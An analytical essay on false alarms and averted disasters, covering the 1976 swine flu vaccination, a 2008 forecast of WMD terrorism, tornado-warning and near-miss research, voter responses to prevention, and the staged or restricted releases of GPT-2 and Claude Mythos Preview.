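*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the government's decision from files and interviews. Neustadt was a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and Fineberg later headed the 2009 pandemic review. They found that when the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but the advisers did not argue over the numbers. Few expected the virus to be very severe.

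David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called for a decision within about two weeks. On 15 March, the day he met Sencer, the health secretary David Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year, twice as many as the 1918 flu had killed. Five days earlier, the warning had been of a modest chance of a pandemic of unknown severity. President Ford announced the campaign later that month, and Congress provided $135 million.

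Injections began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and over who would be liable for side effects. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart disease died shortly after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes for a few days. The deaths were almost certainly a coincidence. When millions of old people receive a vaccine, some will die the next day from unrelated causes, but officials had not warned the public to expect this.

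In late November, doctors in Minnesota and Alabama reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in vaccinated patients. The government halted the campaign on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million civilians. Early analysis suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times as likely, with one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every two million. Those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths. That autumn, investigators found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

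The vaccine cannot have prevented a pandemic, because the virus had stopped spreading seven months before the first injection. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults and other places 10% or less, but swine flu spread in none of them. It also did not spread abroad, where few people were vaccinated. About 170 million Americans were still unvaccinated when the campaign stopped, more than enough for a pandemic.

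This was a false alarm, but not necessarily a foolish one, because advisers who gave a pandemic a 10% chance thought it probably wouldn't happen.

### One decision where there should have been two

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, so they had to start in the spring to have enough by the autumn. The government did not have to decide in March whether to vaccinate everybody.

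Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked what evidence would make them stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because the vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Officials also feared being blamed if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, so, as with Y2K, doing too little seemed a greater risk to their careers than doing too much.

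Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the reasoning with a four-cell table showing a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. In his table, only a pandemic without a programme did avoidable harm. He treated a programme without a pandemic as harmless, but that is what happened, and about 20 people died.

In *Reflections*, the book's last chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg propose that officials write down every assumption behind such a plan and say in advance what evidence would change it. Sencer could have ordered the vaccine in March and made injections depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Without a trigger, Ford had no grounds for changing the plan in the summer, because his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was still possible and that nobody knew how likely it was.

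A rough calculation shows how much the choice of alternative matters. Suppose a fairly mild pandemic would have killed one unvaccinated person in 5,000, and the vaccine would have prevented three quarters of those deaths. Vaccinating 40 million people would then have saved 6,000 lives and caused about 20 deaths. If only lives count, the cost-loss rule favours vaccination when the chance of a pandemic is above 20/6,000, or about 0.3%. Even after eight quiet months, vaccination might have seemed a reasonable bet.

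But that compares vaccination with doing nothing. If the government had kept the vaccine ready and used it at the first new outbreak, it might have saved, say, four fifths of the same people. Vaccinating early would then have saved only 1,200 more, and the threshold would have been 20/1,200, or 1.7%. By October, early vaccination was much harder to justify at that threshold. The argument for waiting depends on vaccinating quickly once an outbreak starts. Sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but this was never tested.

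### Scoring the 2008 forecast

*World at Risk*, the 2008 report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, chaired the commission, and Jim Talent, a former Republican senator, was his deputy.

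Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. In April 2013 two brothers set off bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people. The U.S. Department of Justice charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction (*Suspect in Boston Marathon Attack Charged*, 2013). TIME's *Did the Boston Bombers Really Use WMD?* (2013) explained that the legal term covers even a pressure-cooker bomb. The same year a Mississippi man, James Everett Dutschke, posted letters laced with ricin, a poison the commission had listed among biological weapons. One of the letters threatened the president. Dutschke received a 25-year sentence, according to the department's *Mississippi Man Pleads Guilty in Ricin Letter Investigation*.

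| What counts | Result by the end of 2013 |
|---|---|
| Any weapon of mass destruction under US criminal law | Came true (Boston) |
| Any attack with a biological agent, however small | Came true (ricin letters) |
| A biological or nuclear attack that kills many people | Did not come true |

The last definition is the fair one, because the commission said it had chosen biological and nuclear weapons for their potential to kill the most people. It deliberately left out chemical weapons, whose inclusion would have made the forecast much easier to fulfil. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counted 353 chemical incidents, with only 44 deaths in total.

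The commission should also have said how many deaths it meant. A threshold of 100 deaths would be clear, whereas a threshold of 100 casualties would include the 1984 attack in which the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated salad bars with salmonella. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

Its members could reply that the world did act, and that theirs was a self-defeating warning. But in a January 2010 report card, the commission (2010) gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, citing the late arrival of the swine flu vaccine, and said the risk had kept growing. The commission plainly did not think its condition had been met, though it credited the government with some progress on prevention and could not grade the four years still to come.

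One failed forecast is weak evidence against the forecasters. If they meant a 51% chance, they gave a quiet five years a 49% chance. A sceptic who put the chance at 2% gave a quiet five years a 98% chance, so the outcome favours the sceptic by only two to one.

The pattern of similar forecasts is more damaging. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, published the week after the commission's report, criticized the commission for not explaining how it had reached "more likely than not". It also noted that one commissioner, Graham Allison, had warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade, and in 2004 had called a nuclear attack on America within ten years more likely than not. The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (2012) cited a survey in which 79% of experts thought another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001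 was likely or certain in the United States by the end of 2011.

Later specialists were hardly more cautious. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), Boddie, Watson and colleagues asked 59 experts how likely a biological attack affecting at least 100 people was within ten years. The average answer was 57.5%, but answers ranged from 1% to 100%. No such attack has come to light since. These forecasts covered different events, and they are not independent tests because they often relied on the same assumptions, but they all missed in the same direction.

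### Why no mass-casualty attack came

Biodefence can explain only part of why no large attack happened. Vaccines and drugs would have made an attack less deadly and might have deterred one, though the commission thought they were too weak to deter well. Laboratory security was also patchy. *World at Risk* reports that government inspectors visited five American laboratories holding the most dangerous viruses and found that two had only three or four of 15 recommended security controls. At one, a pedestrian walked in through an unguarded loading dock.

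The best evidence for prevention is al-Qaeda's anthrax programme. It began in 1999 under a Pakistani veterinarian, who quit over his pay, and continued under Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biology in California. Sufaat fled Afghanistan after the American invasion of 2001, and the authorities caught him trying to get back into Malaysia. Outsiders interrupted a real attempt, although nobody can say whether it would have succeeded.

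Few groups have attempted biological attacks. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, such attacks make up about 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks, and most groups prefer guns and bombs. They may avoid biological weapons because they are hard to make, in which case more groups would become interested if making them became easier.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the most informative case because it intended to carry out biological attacks and nobody intervened. It employed some 300 scientists and had an estimated budget of $1 billion. In the early 1990s it tried nine or ten times to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo. These attacks killed nobody and went unnoticed. In one, the cult released a harmless strain of anthrax used in animal vaccines. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

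Aum's biological attacks therefore provide a comparison case without prevention. The authorities were doing nothing to stop them, and they failed because the cult could not carry them out. This is strong evidence that the practical skill required was a serious barrier, but it doesn't show that the barrier is permanent. The commission thought that a virulent strain, spread effectively, could have caused thousands of casualties.

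The American anthrax letters of 2001 support both points. They infected 22 people and killed five. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that such a laboratory was far beyond what terrorists could build. The commission drew the more worrying lesson that a trained biologist might become a terrorist.

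The commission also accepted that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. Its forecast of better-than-even odds of an attack within five years therefore assumed that a group would recruit skilled scientists and that they would succeed where Aum's had failed. That was possible, but the commission gave no good reason to think it probable. The forecast was too high, and the absence of attacks is mostly explained by technical difficulty and a shortage of willing attackers.

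### Mueller's case against alarm

In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argues that Americans have exaggerated foreign threats since 1945. He lists predictions of a third world war, of Soviet economic supremacy and of dozens of countries with nuclear weapons. He thinks overreaction often does more harm than the threat, and that overreaction to terrorism partly helps the terrorists. He also objects to calling biological and chemical arms "weapons of mass destruction", a term Americans mostly used for nuclear bombs during the Cold War.

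In a later lecture, Mueller used the term "massive extrapolation" for the way officials turn one shocking event into a trend. Weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the FBI's director told President Bush that there were 331 potential al-Qaeda operatives in the country. By 2002 intelligence sources were saying 2,000 to 5,000. Investigators found hardly any, but officials decided that the enemy must be well hidden, so the failure to find more could not count as evidence against the threat.

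Mueller is persuasive about this habit, but his list mixes different kinds of case. He can cite direct evidence about the Soviet hazard, since archives have revealed no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. He relies mainly on failed predictions when he discusses the spread of nuclear weapons. Fear of that spread helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so some of those warnings may have been self-defeating rather than exaggerated.

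Biosecurity specialists accept much of his account of the past. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. The specialists reply that a past without catastrophes is a poor guide to a danger that consists mostly of rare catastrophes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* makes this argument, calling deliberate use rare but an important part of the overall risk because it could be so devastating. NDU Press' *A Policymakers Guide* adds that the capability for mass killing does not belong to any one group, so defeating al-Qaeda would not eliminate it.

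A US government planning scenario, which the commission quotes, put the deaths from an anthrax attack on one city at about 13,000. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, the expected toll would be about 130 deaths a year, far above the historical average. There would still be a 95% chance of no attack in five years, so the quiet after 2008 is almost no evidence against a risk of that size. A risk that size would justify considerable spending on biodefence. But a better-than-even chance of an attack within five years implies a chance of at least 13% a year, which is far more than the specialists' argument requires.

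## What false alarms and averted disasters do to later behaviour

Americans might reasonably have paid less attention to the next biological warning after a vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came and several forecasts of terrorist attacks that did not happen. It is hard to tell whether they did, because such warnings come years apart and concern different dangers. Tornado warnings are much easier to study because the US National Weather Service issues so many. About three quarters are false alarms, and researchers can compare how people behave where false alarms are more and less common.

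### How many false alarms are worth heeding

A high rate of false alarms does not mean that the forecasters are doing a bad job. The derivation of the cost-loss rule shows why. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, and that the disaster has a probability of *p*. Anyone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't take it pays nothing if the disaster stays away and *L* if it comes, which averages out at *pL*. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when

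*C* < *pL*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

For decades, meteorologists have judged what a forecast is worth using the rule that a precaution is justified when the chance of harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's cry costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his shouts could be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

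If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold falls to 1%. Someone who responds to 100 alarms, each with a 1% chance of being right, spends 100*C* and on average avoids one loss of *L*, which is the same amount. So alarms can be worth heeding even if up to 99 in 100 are false. The actual share of false alarms should be lower, because forecasters will also raise some alarms when the danger is well above the threshold.

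### When people stop responding

The rule describes what people ought to do. Roulston and Smith's refinement allows for people who respond less as false alarms mount. Forecasters issue a warning when the probability reaches some threshold *p*<sub>w</sub>, and the share of people who respond is

*q* = *p*<sub>w</sub><sup>λ</sup>

where λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everybody responds to every warning and the ordinary rule holds. The higher it is, the more people ignore anything short of near certainty. The expected cost when forecasters give a warning becomes *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*, because some people pay for the precaution and the rest take their chances.

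Suppose a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, people are fairly tolerant of false alarms (λ = 0.2), and forecasts are equally likely to give any probability from 0 to 100%. If forecasters warn at 1%, as the ordinary rule recommends, only 40% of people respond, and the warnings prevent about 40% of the losses. If they wait for 30%, they miss some storms, but 79% of people respond and the warnings prevent about 72% of the losses. Roulston and Smith calculate that 30% is roughly the best threshold in this case, and that using it cuts the total expected cost by more than half. With less tolerant people (λ = 1) and a very cheap precaution, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather.

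The argument for a higher threshold is much weaker when confident forecasts are rare. People who act only on near-certain warnings will then hardly ever receive one, whatever the forecasters do. If they are also very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold lowers the expected cost by less than 5%.

Roulston and Smith chose the formula for *q* for convenience, and they admit that nobody knows much about how people really respond. They would rather have forecasters publish the probability and let people apply their own thresholds.

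### False alarms and tornado deaths

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The two economists estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

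These are large effects, but the evidence is indirect. Simmons and Sutter had data on deaths but not on who had ignored a warning, so they had to assume that false alarms had made people complacent. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that their model did not capture.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring behaviour by surveying people within a month of severe weather in their county and asking what they had done. The odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

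Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such drop in protective action. They ran four online surveys with more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur, and matched the answers to each county's false-alarm ratio over the previous five years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking protective action were 3% to 6% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The surveys were large enough to make an 18% fall in the odds very unlikely, so the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues is real.

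The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be years old. The national comparison by Trainor and colleagues may also partly reflect regional habits, whereas Lim and colleagues allowed for differences between states. And a county's false-alarm ratio is a crude measure. The counties in the south-eastern surveys had averaged about 13 warnings in five years, so one extra tornado would move the ratio by about eight percentage points. Such noise tends to hide a real effect, though the ratios in the study by Trainor and colleagues covered only three years and should have been even noisier.

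Hardly anyone in either survey knew the local false-alarm ratio. Respondents in the south-east put it at 39% on average, when it was about 87%. In the other survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as one or two out of ten. People's estimates didn't reliably follow the real figure in either survey. If false alarms do keep people from sheltering, it is probably not because people count them. They may be copying neighbours or local broadcasters who have grown blasé, or they may live where storms are usually weak and be right to worry less.

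Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken shelter. The simplest explanation is that people who go down to the basement every time remember more wasted trips. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, with no increase in anger. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, but these give little support to the idea that one false alarm makes most people stop listening.

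Unless their skill improves, forecasters can reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes. By 2017 they had raised their threshold for warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But in the 2009 paper, he and Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, which suggests that trading one for the other saves hardly any lives.

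### An experiment with icy roads

An experiment can vary the false-alarm rate while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students act as manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Some students had a computer that advised them to salt when the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which differed between groups. Half of these students also saw the probability of freezing.

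LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results for 354 students. The costs below are the average expected cost of a student's decisions per night. There were 18 freezing nights.

| Threshold for advising salt | Alarms | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
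| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

In a clear case of crying wolf, students whose computer gave the most false alarms did no better than a control group given no advice. Both groups averaged $1,084, though the first would have saved about $120 a night by following the computer's advice. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as Roulston and Smith's argument would suggest, made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance.

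Showing the probability helped much more. At the 20% threshold, it cut the cost from $1,050 to $991, almost halfway to the best possible result of $920, and the students followed the advice more often.

The false-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment cannot show what happens when 95% of alarms are false. Students also had 60 chances to learn and found out the result every night. Seeing probabilities did not always improve their decisions. In earlier versions of the game, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was still the better choice. Those who saw the probability apparently thought it was low enough to risk not salting.

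### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people can take less care after a near miss, even though, unlike a false alarm, it put them in real danger.

In a study summarised on Newswise, members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters made a hypothetical choice about flood insurance. Those told they had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance than the others, and some bought none. In a second scenario, about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, people who had been lucky before were again less willing to leave. The effect appeared among specialists as well as members of the public.

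Participants were wrong to treat luck in an earlier storm as a reason to think the next one less dangerous, because they already had information suggesting that the risk was high. In real life it is less clear that this is a mistake, since people seldom know the odds, and an escape can be some evidence that the danger was smaller than they thought.

How people respond to a near miss depends partly on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, varied the details of an earlier hurricane and found that an escape with no damage made people less likely to protect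 themselves, but an escape with some vivid damage did not. Optimism seems to explain the difference, since people who had escaped unharmed felt more hopeful in general but had the same appetite for risk.

The researchers call the first kind of interpretation "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". According to an article from AIHA, an American association for workplace safety specialists, these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. After the 1994 Air France hijacking, the commandos' success was easy to interpret as resilience, and airlines didn't change their cockpit rules. Someone who wants to keep a precaution in place should therefore be careful about celebrating how well it worked, and would do better to describe how close it came to failing.

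Most of these results come from short imaginary scenarios, and a real case was less discouraging. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied what people did before Hurricane Fran later that year and found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions.

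### What voters reward

Politicians have little reason to pay for precautions if voters give them no credit. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

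Voters can strongly reward governments for disaster relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated in 2011 that aid after the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote in the affected parts of Germany by about seven percentage points, and that around a quarter of the gain remained three years later.

The American voters may simply not have noticed the precautions. If so, the result is not an example of the prevention paradox, which requires people to know about a precaution and then decide that it was unnecessary. A family that receives a relief cheque knows who sent it, but is unlikely to notice that a storm drain has been enlarged. People can also overlook cuts to precautions, as in France, where the shrinking of mask stocks became a scandal only when Covid-19 arrived.

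During Covid-19 everybody knew about the precautions. Damien Bol and colleagues found that western Europeans who answered a survey just after their country's lockdown in spring 2020 were somewhat more likely to support the party of the prime minister or president than those who answered just before it. Dominik Schraff found in Dutch data that trust in politicians had risen along with infections, and argued that fear was responsible, not the lockdown. These surveys measured opinion while people were still frightened, which is too early to test for the paradox.

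New Zealand comes closer to a test. By its election in October 2020, the country had stopped the virus from spreading for months at a time and had recorded 25 deaths. The governing Labour Party won half the vote, its best result in decades. Voters seem to have given the government credit for averting a disaster, probably because the news showed them every night what was happening in places like Italy and New York. Labour fell to 27% in 2023, but by then people were angry about prices and much else, so the fall is weak evidence about whether voters still gave it that credit.

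### What carries over to rare threats

The cost-loss rule applies to any threat, but its probabilities are much harder to check for rare catastrophes. Meteorologists can look at a thousand occasions on which they gave a 10% chance of a storm and see whether about a hundred storms came. Experts might issue one alarm a year about some catastrophe and give each a 1% chance of being right, while a sceptic puts the chance at 0.1%. A century without a disaster would have a 37% chance of happening if the experts were right and a 90% chance if the sceptic were right. A hundred false alarms in a row would therefore favour the sceptic by only about two and a half to one.

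The rule is also hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. If the loss is a million times the cost, the rule calls for action at a probability of one in a million, which nobody can distinguish from one in a hundred million. Almost any alarm, even a made-up one, would then meet the threshold. For such threats, the rule is useful only when there is independent evidence that the probability is above the threshold, such as a direct measurement of the hazard.

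Roulston and Smith's refinement also applies to warnings about rare threats. A higher threshold for warning helps least when confident forecasts are rare, and with an unprecedented threat it may be too late by the time anyone is sure. Experts who wait until they are sure, to protect their credibility, also give up most of the time available for preparation.

Publishing the probability is better advice, but it has problems too. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes a shepherd who gives an honest estimate, finds no wolf, and is still called an alarmist. Even if his estimates are accurate, no wolf will appear nineteen times in twenty. The students' decision to leave the roads unsalted at 20% suggests that other people will hear a small number and do nothing. LeClerc proposed saying how much more likely than usual an event is. That can make people overcautious, and it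 doesn't help with something that has never happened, because there is no usual rate for comparison.

The reassuring results about tornadoes probably do not apply well to emerging threats. Going to the basement takes a few minutes, so people can easily feel relieved afterwards. A vaccination campaign costs hundreds of millions of dollars and may injure people, and its critics will have months to discuss it. The tornado studies also do not show whether a false alarm about one danger makes people doubt a warning about another. It may do so when the same institution issues both, as WHO does. People who already distrust the motives of whoever is warning them, as many do with AI companies, have another reason to ignore a warning, and the surveys of false-alarm ratios were not designed to isolate its effect.

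Explaining why an alarm was false takes little effort and seems likely to help people respond to later warnings, for rare threats as well as common ones. People who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023). Tornado forecasters do not routinely tell the public that a warning was false, or why. Experts on rarer dangers have far fewer alarms to explain and much more time to explain them.

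## AI release warnings from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019, the AI laboratory OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. No obvious harm followed. Seven years later, when the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, critics cited GPT-2 as a reason not to take the warning seriously.

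### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write its own passages. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company released a technical paper and a version about 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

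OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called its decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that some researchers could build the same model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss what such systems would mean.

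OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release." The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), in The Independent, attributed it to OpenAI. The Next Web complained that much of the reporting on GPT-2 was thorough but the headlines were not, and that the public probably still believed the headlines. Even The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a careful April 2026 comparison of the two cases, repeats the phrase as OpenAI's own. Such headlines were predictable once OpenAI publicly withheld the model over "malicious applications," but critics have been judging the company by a more confident claim than it made.

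In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while outside researchers studied the full model.

| 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fears of fake news, impersonation and spam |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Larger versions shared with selected partners |
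| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The partners found that the model could do much of what OpenAI had feared. In one group of readers surveyed by Cornell researchers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions that wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported both these experiments and the lack of misuse, and added that it could not know about every threat.

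### Prevention, false alarm or rehearsal

Withholding GPT-2 probably didn't prevent much. By August, OpenAI had spoken to several groups that had already replicated it, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Anyone could also download the half-size version, whose text readers rated almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91). If machine-written text of this quality was going to cause a flood of fake news, the half-size version should have been enough to start it.

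The staged release therefore gave a rare chance to see what happened without the protection. The comparison was short, because less than three months passed between the last two versions, and it is hard to tell which program wrote a piece of spam. Still, the evidence suggests that the warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm.

The underlying worry that people would misuse language models proved more accurate. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, a more capable successor that outsiders began using in 2020. Their purposes ranged much more widely than political disinformation, and included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers because it expected long fake articles to be the problem,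 but found that the limit made little difference.

There was no strong evidence of misuse for GPT-2, but there were hundreds of cases for GPT-3. Part of this difference is probably due to better detection rather than a hazard that arrived one model later. People used GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, where the company could watch for abuse, but they ran GPT-2 on their own computers.

OpenAI also meant the release as practice for handling high-stakes research. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to do this, and that somebody had to create them if none existed (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, who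 had built an open version of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed work on detecting fake text more than it slowed replication.

Staged release had modest success as a precedent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it. The paper also describes how Stability AI tried something similar in 2022, first offering its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website, and how the model leaked 12 days later. Most companies instead released their models with safeguards.

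OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) later described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributed the caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any mental task) would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and later left the company, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

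The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage, because the reasons it gives are fake news and spam. But his "none of it" is too strong, because Clark's remark about needing examples sounds a lot like practising for something bigger.

Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI seemed to be drawing. He argued that if people treat GPT-2 as proof that caution is alarmist, a company will need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it holds anything back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly warned that it would be dangerous to conclude that OpenAI had looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. They have a good case. The precaution caused a nine-month delay and somewhat hindered research on detection, so under the cost-loss rule even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it, although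 it had little chance of working.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

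Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools, which Anthropic expected fairly soon. The announcement does not use the words "too dangerous to release" either, but it said that Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

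Anthropic's delay had a clearer purpose than OpenAI's in 2019. It gave programmers time to fix specific faults, as they had done before 2000, whereas OpenAI's delay had mainly allowed time for discussion.

Two months later Anthropic released a successor for general use, with safeguards. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended. He noted that Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei had all signed the GPT-2 announcement before moving to Anthropic, and accused them of using the same strategy for seven years: "scare, hype, release".

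His remark about the world not ending is a clear example of the prevention paradox. During those two months, only selected organisations had the model, and they were using it to repair software, so serious harm was unlikely even if the danger was real. The June release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it wanted to release such models with safeguards, though two months may not have been long enough to develop good ones.

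Other sceptics pointed out, more persuasively, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. If the two models really were about equally capable, GPT-5.5 would be an unprotected comparison.

### Outside tests of the hacking claims

The research group Epoch AI checked this in June. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that the argument had often treated as one. An attacker must first find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it.

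Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, most of which measure the second skill, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. GPT-5.5 is therefore a weaker comparison than it seemed, though the two intervals overlap.

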